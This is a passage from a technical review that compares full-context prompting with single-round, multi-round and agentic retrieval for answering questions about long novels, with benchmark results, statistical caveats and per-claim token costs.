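Three filters then reduced 11,584 questions to 1,124. GPT-4o searched the web to confirm each answer, and a count of Google results helped remove questions that few readers would ask. Finally, four models tried to answer without the book, and Du and colleagues dropped every question that any model got right. This last filter removed the most questions, but it missed some. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the four models, later answered 10.4% of the remaining questions correctly without the book, and o1 had the highest such score, 11.7%.

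Du and colleagues also checked 100 of the final questions by hand and found 95 fully correct, so even a perfect reader might score only about 95%. GPT-4o graded the answers, and its grades closely matched human ones in a sample of 100.

### Models that can hold every book

In the single-round runs, an embedding model ranked 512-token excerpts, and the answering model received the top three and could decline to answer if they weren't enough. In the multi-round runs, the model wrote up to eight queries of its own and received three excerpts for each. Four of the models have million-token context windows, which can hold any book in the collection. Gemini 2.5 Flash ran twice, once with long reasoning before it answered and once without.

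| Model | Three excerpts | Up to eight searches | Whole book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.1% | 60.6% | 79.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | 47.1% | 53.6% | 72.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50.7% | 58.1% | 72.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.5% | 52.9% | 68.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 48.8% | 50.1% | 49.6% |

In four of the five runs, the whole book beat three excerpts by 21 to 30 points and multi-round retrieval by 14 to 19. With 1,124 questions, the standard error of a difference between two independent runs is about two points, so chance can't explain these gaps. In the fifth run, GPT-4.1-mini gained nothing from the whole book. With three excerpts, it did about as well as the larger GPT-4.1, but with the full text it scored 22.5 points lower, so its weakness was in reading long prompts.

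### Books that don't fit the window

Averaged over all the models, whole-book prompting scored 27.7%, well below single-round retrieval (48.1%) and multi-round retrieval (55.8%), because Du and colleagues counted a question as a failure whenever the book was too long for the model's context window. Claude Opus 4, with reasoning, scored 13.9% on the full set but 74.3% on the books that fit in its window. Qwen3, which had a 32,000-token window, scored zero.

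Du and colleagues also compared the methods using only questions about books that fit in each model's context window. On these questions, whole-book prompting scored 62.4% on average, 10.9 percentage points above single-round retrieval and 4.4 above multi-round retrieval.

The 4.4-point lead averages two very different results. In the five runs with million-token windows, whole-book prompting beat multi-round retrieval by 13.3 points. In the nine runs with windows of 128,000 or 200,000 tokens, multi-round retrieval was slightly ahead, at 59.7% against 59.1%.

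Formatting errors may have caused much of that tie. The prompt told models to put the answer between markers so that a program could find it, and some models often failed to do so after reading a whole book. The program couldn't read 31.1% of o1's answers, about 26% of Claude Sonnet 4's and 15.2% of o4-mini's. If these answers counted as wrong, and the models would have been right on them as often as on the rest, o1's whole-book accuracy would rise from 51.7% to 75%, compared with 64.4% for multi-round retrieval. The whole book would then lead in eight of the nine runs, all except o4-mini's. Both assumptions are uncertain, since a model that fails to follow a formatting instruction after 150,000 tokens may also make more mistakes about the story.

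### Accuracy on longer books

All three methods did worse on longer books. Du and colleagues compared accuracy on books of up to 128,000 tokens with accuracy on the full collection, and found drops of 6.8 points for single-round retrieval, 5.5 for multi-round retrieval and 6.3 for the whole book. These drops understate the difference between short and long books because the full collection includes the short ones, which account for 165 of its 1,124 questions. Accuracy on the longer books alone works out to about 8.0, 6.4 and 7.4 points lower than on the short ones.

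Du and colleagues conclude that multi-round retrieval handles length best, but the three drops differ by only a point or so, which is too little to show that, especially as each length group has different books and questions. The more useful finding is that, with such similar drops, retrieval didn't catch up with full-context prompting as novels grew towards a million tokens. Gemini 2.5 Pro's whole-book accuracy stayed about the same at every length, while that of the other million-token models fell.

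### Signs that the search was the weak point

With three excerpts, every model scored between 43.5% and 52.3%, although the same models differed by 30 points when they read whole books. The models were either all right or all wrong on 66.7% of the questions with three excerpts, compared with 34.6% with the whole book and 25.4% with multi-round retrieval. This would be expected if success depended mostly on whether the three excerpts contained the answer.

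The models often declined to answer for lack of evidence. Du and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Pro was wrong in 17.8% of its answers and right on 50.1% of all questions, so it must have answered about 61% of the questions and declined the other 39%. If it had guessed on those questions and been right as often as it was without any text, its score would have risen by only about four points.

More searching recovered some of the missing evidence. Of the questions that no model could answer from three excerpts, 72.6% were answered by at least one model after several searches. This measure is generous because it counts a question as solved even if only one run out of 16 got it right.

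The benefit depended on whether a model knew when to keep searching. Du and colleagues describe this with a simple formula. Suppose that after each search, a model answers correctly with probability a, answers wrongly with probability e, and otherwise searches again. If the rounds are independent and there is no limit on their number, its final accuracy is:

a / (a + e)

With a = 0.3 and e = 0.1, accuracy rises from 30% after one search to 75% in the end. If e is 0.3, accuracy rises only to 50%, because the model stops with a wrong answer more often.

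The results roughly follow this pattern. GPT-4.1-mini, which was wrong in 39.7% of the answers it gave from three excerpts, gained only 1.3 points from further searches. Claude Opus 4, with reasoning, was wrong in 12.3% and gained 17.2 points. But Claude scored 64.8%, while the formula predicts nearly 88%. The rounds aren't independent, since a question that the first search doesn't resolve is probably harder for the next one too. Every model was less accurate on questions for which it made more searches. DeepSeek-R1 scored lower with multi-round retrieval (40.3%) than with a single round (48.8%).

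### Three excerpts from a long novel

Three 512-token excerpts total 1,536 tokens, or about 0.6% of a 250,000-token novel, a typical length for English novels in SagaScale. Eight searches can return at most 24 different excerpts, or 4.9% of the novel. NoCha's 50 excerpts covered 17% of a book on average. Covering the same share of a typical SagaScale novel would take 83 excerpts of 512 tokens.

Such a small retrieval budget makes whole-book prompting look better. On NoCha, GPT-4o scored 27.6 points higher with the whole book than with five excerpts, but only 7.3 points higher than with 50. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 29.5-point lead with the whole book on SagaScale is close to the five-excerpt gap. SagaScale shows that full-context prompting beats very sparse retrieval and, for strong models, also beats up to eight small searches. It provides little evidence of how the same models would do with 50 or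 100 excerpts.

DeepSeek-R1 wrote the questions from excerpts that a search had already found, which may have helped retrieval a little, since few questions may be about passages that are very hard to find. However, the search queries were sentences based on the plot summary, not the final questions.

### A comparison that depends on the question

*LaRA* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that neither method was consistently better. Its 2,326 test cases cover novels, academic papers and company financial reports, with texts of about 32,000 or 128,000 tokens. The retrieval pipeline combined BM25 with embeddings and returned five 600-token excerpts, together about 2.3% of a 128,000-token text. On average across 11 models, full-context prompting scored 2.4 points higher on the shorter texts, and retrieval scored 3.7 points higher on the longer ones.

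The average combines four kinds of task with very different results. In location questions, the answer is in one sentence or paragraph. Reasoning questions require an inference or calculation, and comparison questions require evidence from two parts of the text. The fourth kind, which Li and colleagues call hallucination detection, asks about something the text never mentions, and the correct response is to say so. The table shows results for the longer texts. A minus sign in the last column means that retrieval did better.

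| Task | GPT-4o, whole text | GPT-4o, excerpts | Average lead of the whole text, 11 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 87.7% | 82.2% | −5.3 |
| Reasoning | 79.4% | 70.3% | −1.4 |
| Comparison | 64.7% | 40.8% | +14.3 |
| Not in the text | 56.3% | 67.3% | −22.4 |
| All four | 72.0% | 65.2% | −3.7 |

Retrieval's overall lead depends on the last task, which makes up a quarter of the score. Without that task, prompting with the whole text leads by about 2.6 points on average, and its lead with GPT-4o grows from 6.9 to 12.8 points.

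Li and colleagues suggest that excerpts help on this task because they contain less distracting text, which may be part of the reason. But a model given five excerpts that don't answer the question will tend to respond that the information is missing, which is always correct on this task. It would respond the same way if the search had missed an answer that was in the text. GPT-4o's high score on false NoCha claims with five excerpts had the same weakness.

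Most of retrieval's 3.7-point average lead comes from one small open-weight model, Mistral-Nemo-12B, which scored 15.2% with the long texts and 53.3% with excerpts. Without it, the average lead is 0.2 points.

The models did worse on novels than on other texts, and the gap between the two methods was smaller. Li and colleagues attribute this to repetitive sentences in fiction, which make details harder to locate. Another possible reason is that GPT-4o wrote the location and reasoning questions from segments of about 10,000 tokens, so few of them would need evidence from across a whole novel. Du and colleagues raise a similar objection and add that over 75% of the reasoning questions about the longer novels start with "why".

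### Near-ties on multiple-choice questions

*LongBench v2* tested a much wider range of retrieval amounts. For each of its 503 multiple-choice questions, models received between 4 and 256 excerpts of 512 tokens, in their original order. Qwen2.5 scored highest with about 32,000 tokens of excerpts, 4.1 points above its full-text score. GPT-4o's best retrieval score, with 256 excerpts, was 0.6 points below its full-text score.

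GPT-4o's tie is less informative than it looks, because retrieving 256 excerpts would have returned the entire text for more than half of the questions. The excerpts total about 131,000 tokens, while the median text in the benchmark has 54,000 words, or roughly 70,000 tokens.

The result for Qwen2.5 is also uncertain. The 4.1-point difference is about 21 questions, or 1.3 standard errors if the runs are treated as independent. The full-text runs were also at a disadvantage, because the researchers cut out the middle of any text too long for the 128,000-token window. At least 108 of the 503 texts must have lost content this way, since they were longer than 128,000 words, while the search could presumably still draw on the complete texts.

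Only 72 of the questions are about novels, and the paper doesn't report retrieval results for them separately.

### A noisy test with scores near zero

*When Context Overwhelms* (2026) compared the two methods using K2-Think-v2, a reasoning model with a million-token window, and varied the number of documents and the share of irrelevant ones. On NarrativeQA's stories, the F1 score was 0.0481 with the full text, 0.0351 with retrieval and 0.0497 with both. The study suggests that excerpts may lose a story's coherence.

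These low scores reflect the length of the answers more than their accuracy. F1 measures shared words, so if the reference answer has three words, a 150-word response that includes all three scores only 0.039. The model in the study wrote out its reasoning at length, so none of its answers exactly matched the reference. A method that made the model write shorter responses could therefore score higher without being right more often.

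On HotpotQA, the F1 scores were similar, but 10.3% of answers contained unsupported statements with retrieval, compared with 12.3% with the full text. This slight advantage for retrieval is weak evidence about novels because HotpotQA's passages are short.

### Checking reviewers' claims against a paper

The task closest in form to NoCha uses research papers instead of novels. In *Peerify* (Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026), models check claims that peer reviewers made about papers, labeling each claim as supported, partially supported, not supported or impossible to determine. The model reads either the entire manuscript or the top ten passages, which together with the instructions come to about a tenth as many tokens.

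On 300 claims with human labels, GPT-5-mini scored 31.7% with the full manuscript and 29.7% with the best of four search methods, a difference of six claims. The four methods averaged about 28%, so choosing the best one after seeing the results narrowed the gap slightly. Because removing the search hardly helped, Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues conclude that the models' reasoning limited accuracy more than the search did.

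However, both scores are below the 35.7% a model would get by always answering "partially supported", the most common label, which applies to 107 of the 300 claims. The labels are a likely cause. Two language models first labelled the claims from the authors' replies to the reviewers, and the human labels match the automatic ones 90.3% of the time. A model given only the manuscript doesn't have those replies, and neither more text nor a better search can supply evidence that isn't in the manuscript.

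Results for the other models were also mixed. Qwen3-8B scored 8 points higher with the full manuscript than with its best search method, Qwen2.5-7B scored about 8 points lower, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the same.

Retrieval did better on two other sets of claims in the study. One has 500 true statements taken from the papers. o4-mini accepted 90.4% of them with retrieved passages and 86.6% with the full manuscript. It accepted 98.8% when given only the paragraph each statement came from, so irrelevant text seemed to lower its acceptance rate. But this set has no false statements, so a model that accepted everything would get a perfect score.

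The second set has 800 claims by reviewers, labeled based on the manuscript. On this set, o4-mini scored 51.4% with retrieval and 44.2% with the full text. The correct label for 359 of the claims is "not determined". As in LaRA, a model given little of the text may choose that answer more readily and score higher as a result.

To check some reviewers' claims, like some false claims about novels, a reader must find out whether something is missing from the text. For example, a reviewer may say that a paper reports no ablation (a test that removes one component of a system at a time). Reading the full text to check this is much easier with a manuscript of about 20,000 tokens than with a novel.

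### Why the studies disagree

The studies used very different amounts of text in their retrieval runs. This table lists one strong or mid-sized model from each study and shows how much better it scored with the whole text than in the retrieval runs described above.

| Study | Length of a typical text, tokens | Retrieved text, tokens | Share of the text | Lead of the whole text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
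| Du and colleagues (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 250,000 | 1,500 | 0.6% | 29.5 points |
| Li and colleagues (GPT-4o) | 128,000 | 3,000 | 2.3% | 6.9 points |
| Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues (GPT-5-mini) | 19,000 | 2,000 | 10% | 2.0 points |
| NoCha, k = 50 (GPT-4o) | 127,000 | 18,000 | 17% | 7.3 points |
| *LongBench v2*, 256 excerpts (GPT-4o) | 70,000 | up to 131,000 | 100% for most texts | 0.6 points |

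Whole-book prompting has its largest lead over retrieval where the pipeline retrieved the least text, and its smallest where the pipeline could return nearly all of it. Between these extremes, the lead doesn't clearly follow the amount retrieved, because the tasks and models also differ. Comparisons within one study are better evidence that the amount matters. In LaRA, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-72B kept rising as the pipeline returned more excerpts, up to 30, while the smaller Qwen2.5-7B did best with an intermediate number.

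The result also depends on whether the evidence is in one passage or several. In LaRA, full-context prompting led retrieval by about 15 points on comparison questions at both text lengths, but had no average lead on location questions at either. Li and colleagues found two main causes of retrieval's failures on comparison questions. Some questions describe one half of the comparison in detail and barely mention the other, so the search finds only the first. Others use abstract terms that match neither passage well. A claim that a character grows kinder over a novel would have both problems. A benchmark with many comparison questions will favour full-context prompting, while one with mostly single-passage questions may produce a tie.

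In their review of retrieval methods, *When Retrieval Succeeds and Fails*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) recommend giving models the full text for reasoning over books. LaRA supports that advice for comparison questions and for strong models, but not for a weak model that has to find a single detail.

Even with the same questions and excerpts, which method does better can depend on how well the model reads long prompts. On LaRA's longer texts, full-context prompting led retrieval by 6.9 points with GPT-4o, 7.9 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 9.7 with Gemini 1.5 Pro, but trailed it by 7.4 points with Qwen2.5-7B and 38.1 with Mistral-Nemo. An average over many models therefore depends on how many weak ones it includes. None of these comparisons used the strongest models of late 2026. Those models should have less trouble with whole novels, but they may also make better use of a large set of excerpts.

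Testing models on books they have memorised tends to hide a difference between the methods. If a model already knows the answers to half of the questions, it can get them right with either method, and a 30-point gap on the other half shrinks to 15 overall. Li and colleagues point out that Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 100% on NarrativeQA in one earlier evaluation, which suggests that it had seen the stories or the questions in training. They replaced the characters' names in LaRA's novels to reduce this effect, while Du and colleagues removed the questions that models could answer from memory. In *LongBench v2*, GPT-4o got 40.0% of the single-document questions right without any text and 48.6% with it. Guessing would give 25%, so part of its score probably came from memory, which limits how much the choice of method can change the score.

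Researchers also have to decide how to handle texts that exceed a model's context window. NoCha leaves them out of the whole-book scores, SagaScale counts them as failures in its main results, and LongBench v2 removes the middle of the text, so the scores measure different things. Counting failures makes sense for someone who has to use a particular model on every book, but those failures reflect the size of the window rather than how well the model reads.

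When the middle of a book is cut to fit the context window, a model can be marked wrong for missing evidence it never received. Li and colleagues suspected this had happened on ∞Bench, the benchmark on which Yu, Xu and Akkiraju found that retrieval can beat full-context prompting. Its novels average more than 180,000 tokens, so a 128,000-token window leaves out about 30% of an average book. Li and colleagues instead divided each long book into parts that fitted the window, asked Qwen2.5-7B the question about each part, and let it decline when a part didn't contain the answer. They then took the answer with the most votes. On the multiple-choice questions, the model's accuracy rose from 67.7% to 87.9%, well above the 76.0% that GPT-4o scored with the middle removed.

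Restoring the missing text probably explains much of that gain, but the method also gave the small model shorter prompts and several attempts at each question. The experiment doesn't separate these effects. It does show that a low "whole-book" score on ∞Bench can come from a prompt that contained only part of the book.

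## Searching in several rounds, choosing a route, and cost

A single search has to find all the evidence with one query, while reading the whole book takes far more tokens for every question. Two methods fall between these extremes. In multi-round retrieval, the model searches again when the first excerpts aren't enough. In routing, it reads a few excerpts first, then the whole book only if the excerpts aren't enough to answer the question.

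### How the rounds work

Multi-round retrieval repeats a short cycle:

1. The model searches the book, usually with the claim itself as the first query.
2. It reads the excerpts that come back.
3. It decides whether they are enough to judge the claim.
4. If they aren't, it writes a new query for whatever is missing and searches again.
5. If they are, or if it has no searches left, it answers.

A second search helps most when the first one reveals what to look for. For example, a model may need to check the claim that the narrator of *Everyone on This Train Is a Suspect* gives no early hint of the first death. Searching with that claim is unlikely to find his remark about a drink. But the first excerpts may show that someone poisoned the victim, and a model that then searches for mentions of the victim and drinks could find the remark.

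A model that can search several times can also check a claim one detail at a time. For the claim about Sonya's friends in *Inheritance*, it can follow the first search with a query about Owen's family.

More rounds of searching don't help when no query can describe the evidence. The model could search *Yellowface* many times for a confrontation between Patricia and June and still not know whether it had missed the scene. It can also stop too early. If an excerpt seems to show all the writers staying behind for the festival, the model has no reason to search for Juliet, who went to the gorge. In SagaScale, allowing up to eight searches raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by about 10 points but left it 19 points below its whole-book score.

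### Agents that search a book themselves

An agent is a model that can run commands, such as searching a file, and use the results to choose its next step. In *Is Progressive Disclosure All You Need for Long-Context Agents?*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave agents novels from ∞Bench as text files and let them decide what to read. The agents ran in three programs, Codex, Claude Code and Pi.

They also tested progressive disclosure, in which the agent sees a short description of the book, then a table of contents, and opens only the chapters it needs. For the table, a language model described each chapter in one or two sentences and listed the people and places in that chapter. In a deeper version, every chapter's description stayed in the prompt from the start.

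For comparison, a conventional pipeline combined BM25 with embeddings, reranked the results and gave the model the best excerpts once. These are the scores on ∞Bench's English questions with short written answers:

| Program and model | One search | Agent with the plain file | Agent with a table of contents | Agent with all descriptions loaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pi, GPT-5.4-mini | 62.1 | 71.6 | 72.6 | 51.2 |
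| Pi, Qwen3.6-27B | 54.4 | 68.1 | 69.1 | 59.3 |
| Codex, GPT-5.4-mini | – | 74.1 | 75.2 | 73.8 |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | – | 68.9 | 71.7 | 72.6 |

With the same model, an agent that searched the plain file scored 9 to 14 points higher than the single search. The agent had no limit on how much text it could read, which may explain part of the gap. According to its logs, the agent in Codex searched the file for the names in each question and read only the passages around them. This is multi-round retrieval with an exact word search instead of BM25.

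The table of contents added only 1 to 3 points, and most of these gains were no larger than the variation between repeated runs. Loading all the descriptions at once lowered scores in Pi by 9 to 20 points compared with the plain file. He et al. think the descriptions crowded the prompt before the agent had chosen a chapter.

The agents may have answered the multiple-choice questions partly from memory. The books are well-known novels with the names changed, and in some logs the agent recognises the original. The study also didn't test putting the entire novel in the prompt, so it shows that agents beat a single search but not how they compare with full-context prompting.

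The agent's searches became much less reliable when it had to find the right book among 20. GPT-5.4-mini in Codex scored 25.7 with the plain files and 46.2 with tables of contents. With the plain files, it used 68.3 million tokens per question, which would cost about $52 without any discount for repeated text. At the same rate, putting one ∞Bench novel of 190,000 tokens in the prompt would cost about 15 cents. When the user knows which novel a question is about, it is therefore better to put that novel in the prompt than to have an agent search a library for it.

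### Reading the text again

An agent can also reread the whole text. In *MemReread* (Ji, Weng and colleagues, 2026), the model reads 5,000 tokens at a time and keeps short notes, which it rewrites as it goes. At the end, it checks whether the notes answer the question. If they don't, it writes a narrower question, rereads the entire text with that question in mind, and adds the answer to its notes. It can reread the text up to three times.

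This method addresses a weakness of reading in order. One test question asks for the father of the director of *The Seven Madmen*. The text names Leopoldo Torre Nilsson's father before it reveals that Torre Nilsson directed the film. The father's name doesn't appear relevant on the first reading, but by the second the model has the director's name and can look for his father. Detective novels similarly present clues before it is clear why they matter.

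On questions of this kind, a trained model with 4 billion parameters averaged 58.4% over texts of 8,000 to a million tokens. A standard retrieval pipeline using a model of the same size averaged 36.1%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, averaged 56.8%. At 128,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, the small model scored 54.7% and DeepSeek 53.1%, which is a tie given only 128 questions at each length. Rereading had a clear advantage only in the longest texts, where the small model scored 45.3% and DeepSeek 25.8%.

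Ji and colleagues also replaced the rereading with searches, which lowered the average to 34.5%. An earlier system that reads the text only once scored 44.6%, so the searches may have hurt more than they helped. But the model had learned to reread rather than to use search results, so the comparison puts retrieval at somewhat of a disadvantage.

A faster version rereads only the top eighth of the text, as ranked by BM25, in its original order. It averaged 53.1% and ran about 2.4 times as fast as full rereading. Because the model has already read everything once, BM25 searches with a specific question instead of the original one.

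These texts are collections of Wikipedia passages, and a question about them usually needs two or three explicit facts, so the results are weak evidence for questions about a character's motives. Rereading also uses many tokens. Three extra passes through an average NoCha novel would bring the total to more than 500,000 tokens for one claim.

### Self-Route

Reading everything is wasteful if a few excerpts already contain the answer. Zhuowan Li, Cheng Li and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Augmented Generation or Long-Context LLMs?*, found that models gave the same answer from excerpts as from the full text on 63% of questions, although some of those answers were wrong. They designed Self-Route to use the full text only for the other questions.

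The model first receives the top five excerpts of 300 words each and may reply "unanswerable". If it gives an answer, that answer is final. If it declines, it gets the full text and tries again. The average number of input tokens is:

excerpt tokens + share of questions declined × full-text tokens

Across nine datasets, Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 49.7 with the full text, 37.3 with excerpts and 46.4 with Self-Route, which used 38% as many tokens as the full text. GPT-4o averaged 48.7, 32.6 and 48.9, with 61% as many tokens. Two of the datasets are the ∞Bench novels:

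| Model and questions | Full text | Excerpts | Self-Route | Answered from excerpts | Tokens, relative to full text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, written answers | 43.1 | 19.5 | 37.5 | 56% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, multiple choice | 85.6 | 51.1 | 76.9 | 62% | 33% |
| GPT-4o, written answers | 32.4 | 14.4 | 35.0 | 27% | 73% |
| GPT-4o, multiple choice | 76.4 | 41.0 | 77.3 | 47% | 53% |

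GPT-4o did no worse with routing, perhaps because it declined to answer more often. Many of these novels are also longer than its context window, so its "full text" was probably incomplete, and retrieval could reach parts that were missing.

The saving also depends on k, the number of excerpts retrieved. With more excerpts, the first step uses more tokens but the model declines to answer less often. Across all datasets, total token use was lowest at k = 5. With one excerpt, Self-Route scored 37.9 and plain retrieval scored 20.2. Above 50 excerpts, both came close to the full-text score.

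### When the model doesn't notice what is missing

Self-Route works only if the model can tell that its excerpts are inadequate. Gemini answered 143 of the 229 multiple-choice questions from excerpts, and it got 20 fewer right overall than with the full text. If its full-text answers were the same in both runs, at least 20 of those 143 answers were wrong. The problem was worse with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which declined to answer only 10 of the 229 questions from excerpts and got more than half of the others wrong. Answer options may make this worse, since one of them can look plausible with very little evidence.

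The questions that models did decline to answer show where retrieval has trouble. Among those about NarrativeQA's stories, Gemini classified most as implicit, meaning that the answer depends on understanding the whole text. Global claims about a novel are similar, and if an excerpt misleads the model about such a claim, the model won't request the full book.

SagaScale's later results indicate how much accuracy routing could lose. With three excerpts, Gemini 2.5 Pro declined about 39% of the questions and answered about 11% wrongly. If the declined questions were sent to the whole-book run, the model could lose points only on those wrong answers, so it would score at least 69%, compared with 79.6% for always reading the book. That minimum is still above the 60.6% it reached with up to eight searches. Du and colleagues didn't test this combination, and the estimate assumes that the whole-book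 answers would stay the same.

Training can improve a model's decision about when to stop rereading. Ji and colleagues trained their model with a larger reward for correct answers that took fewer rereadings and a smaller penalty for wrong answers that came after more rereadings. The trained model hardly ever reread a text when it could answer the question in one pass, and it reread more when a question needed more steps.

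Another way to route is to ask the model about both versions of a claim using retrieved excerpts, and give it the whole book only if it labels both versions the same. In NoCha, GPT-4o gave identical labels to 67% of pairs at k = 5, 51% at k = 25 and 46% at k = 50. For a novel of average length, this rule would use 69%, 58% and 61% as many tokens, respectively, as reading the book for every claim. It would use the fewest at k = 25, because at k = 50 the extra excerpts add more tokens than the avoided readings save. The rule would lower pair accuracy by at most about five points, the share of pairs in which GPT-4o got both labels wrong.

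### What one judgement costs

An average NoCha novel has 127,324 tokens, and a 285-word excerpt has about 368. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens for Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists GPT-6 Astra at $10 and the smaller GPT-6.1 Sol at $2. Google charges 75 cents for Gemini 3.8 Flash, which will rise to $1.50 in January 2027. The table shows the input cost of judging one claim, in US cents:

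| Text in the prompt | Tokens | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 5 | 1,840 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| k = 25 | 9,200 | 7.4 | 9.2 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| k = 50 | 18,400 | 14.7 | 18.4 | 3.7 | 1.4 |
| Whole novel | 127,324 | 101.9 | 127.3 | 25.5 | 9.5 |
| Whole novel, read from cache | 127,324 | 2.5 | 12.7 | 1.3 | 1.0 |

The instructions and the claim add a few hundred tokens, and token counts for the same text differ slightly between companies' models. At full price, sending the whole novel costs about 7 times as much as sending 50 excerpts and 69 times as much as sending five. The choice of model affects the cost as much as the choice of method does, since sending the entire novel to Gemini 3.8 Flash costs less than sending 50 excerpts to Fable 5.2.

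Output tokens cost more than input tokens. At Fable 5.2's price of $40 per million output tokens, 1,000 tokens of reasoning and explanation cost 4 cents, more than twice the cost of reading five excerpts. Cutting k from 25 to 5 therefore saves a smaller share of the total bill than the table suggests.

The longest novels cost more per token because OpenAI doubles GPT-6 Astra's input price for prompts above 272,000 tokens. The longest book in NoCha has 336,288 tokens, so one full reading costs $6.73 instead of $3.36. The price of 50 excerpts doesn't change with the length of the book.

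Each round of searching costs more than the one before, because the program normally sends the model everything from the earlier rounds again. If each of r searches returns e tokens, the model reads e × r × (r + 1) / 2 tokens in all. Eight searches with five excerpts each return about 14,700 tokens, but the model reads about 66,000, roughly half of an average novel.

### Asking again about the same book

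Prompt caching makes repeated questions about the same book much cheaper. The model provider stores the processed beginning of a prompt for a limited time and charges less when the next prompt starts with the same text. The book therefore has to come before the claim, as it does in NoCha's prompt. Retrieval benefits little because the excerpts change with each claim.

A cached token costs a tenth of the normal price with GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash, a twentieth with GPT-6.1 Sol and a fortieth with Fable 5.2. The software directory TrustList's page *GPT-6.2 Astra* also lists a twentieth for that newer model, with input at $8 per million tokens. Reading a cached novel therefore costs about as much as reading 35 new excerpts with GPT-6 Astra, but only 9 with Fable 5.2.

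Storing the book costs extra. OpenAI charges 1.25 times the input price to keep it for 30 minutes and 2.5 times for 12 hours. Google charges by the hour, at about 6 cents an hour for an average novel with Gemini 3.8 Flash. For the earlier Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic charges 1.25 times the input price for five minutes and twice the input price for an hour.

These charges are small if there are many questions. A typical NoCha book has about 30 claims. Judging them separately with GPT-6 Astra costs $38.20 if the model reads the whole book at full price each time, and $5.28 with a 30-minute cache. Giving it 50 new excerpts for each claim costs $5.52. With Fable 5.2, caching the whole book costs $2.01, assuming cache storage costs 1.25 times the input price, as it does for Opus 4.8. Using 25 excerpts per claim costs $2.21. Retrieval remains much cheaper only when k is small, at 44 cents for five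 excerpts per claim.

Someone with a single question pays the full price, as does someone who returns the next day. Google halves its input and output prices for work that can wait, but this discount applies to both methods, so it hardly changes which is cheaper.

### All the questions in one prompt

Whole-book prompting can also look cheap in a test if all the questions are asked at once. In a 2024 rerun of NovelQA's multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 scored 67.89% with ten 1,000-character excerpts per question, at a total cost of $52.80, and 67.81% with whole novels, at $99.80. In this rerun, retrieval was about as accurate as whole-book prompting and cost about half as much.

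But the whole-novel run put all of a book's questions into a single prompt, so GPT-4 processed each of the 88 novels only once. People usually ask one question, read the answer and then think of another. Asking the roughly 2,300 questions separately would have cost about $2,590, or 49 times as much as retrieval.

Prompt caching would remove most of that difference. With a 25% surcharge for storing each novel and a 90% discount on later readings, the separate questions would cost about $375, or about $190 at Fable 5.2's larger discount. Retrieval would still cost only between a seventh and a quarter as much, because it used so little text.

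The tie in accuracy is less certain than the costs. Each method had only one run, and some of the novels exceed a million words, far more than GPT-4 could take in, so some of its whole-novel answers must have been based on incomplete books.

NoCha could not use a single prompt for all its claims, because showing a model both versions of a claim would reveal that one of them had to be false. A reader who wants to check 30 unrelated claims could put them all in one prompt, so the whole novel would add only about 4,200 tokens per claim, the length of 11 or 12 excerpts. The NovelQA rerun doesn't show whether answering so many questions together lowers accuracy, because it didn't test GPT-4 on the whole book with one question at a time.
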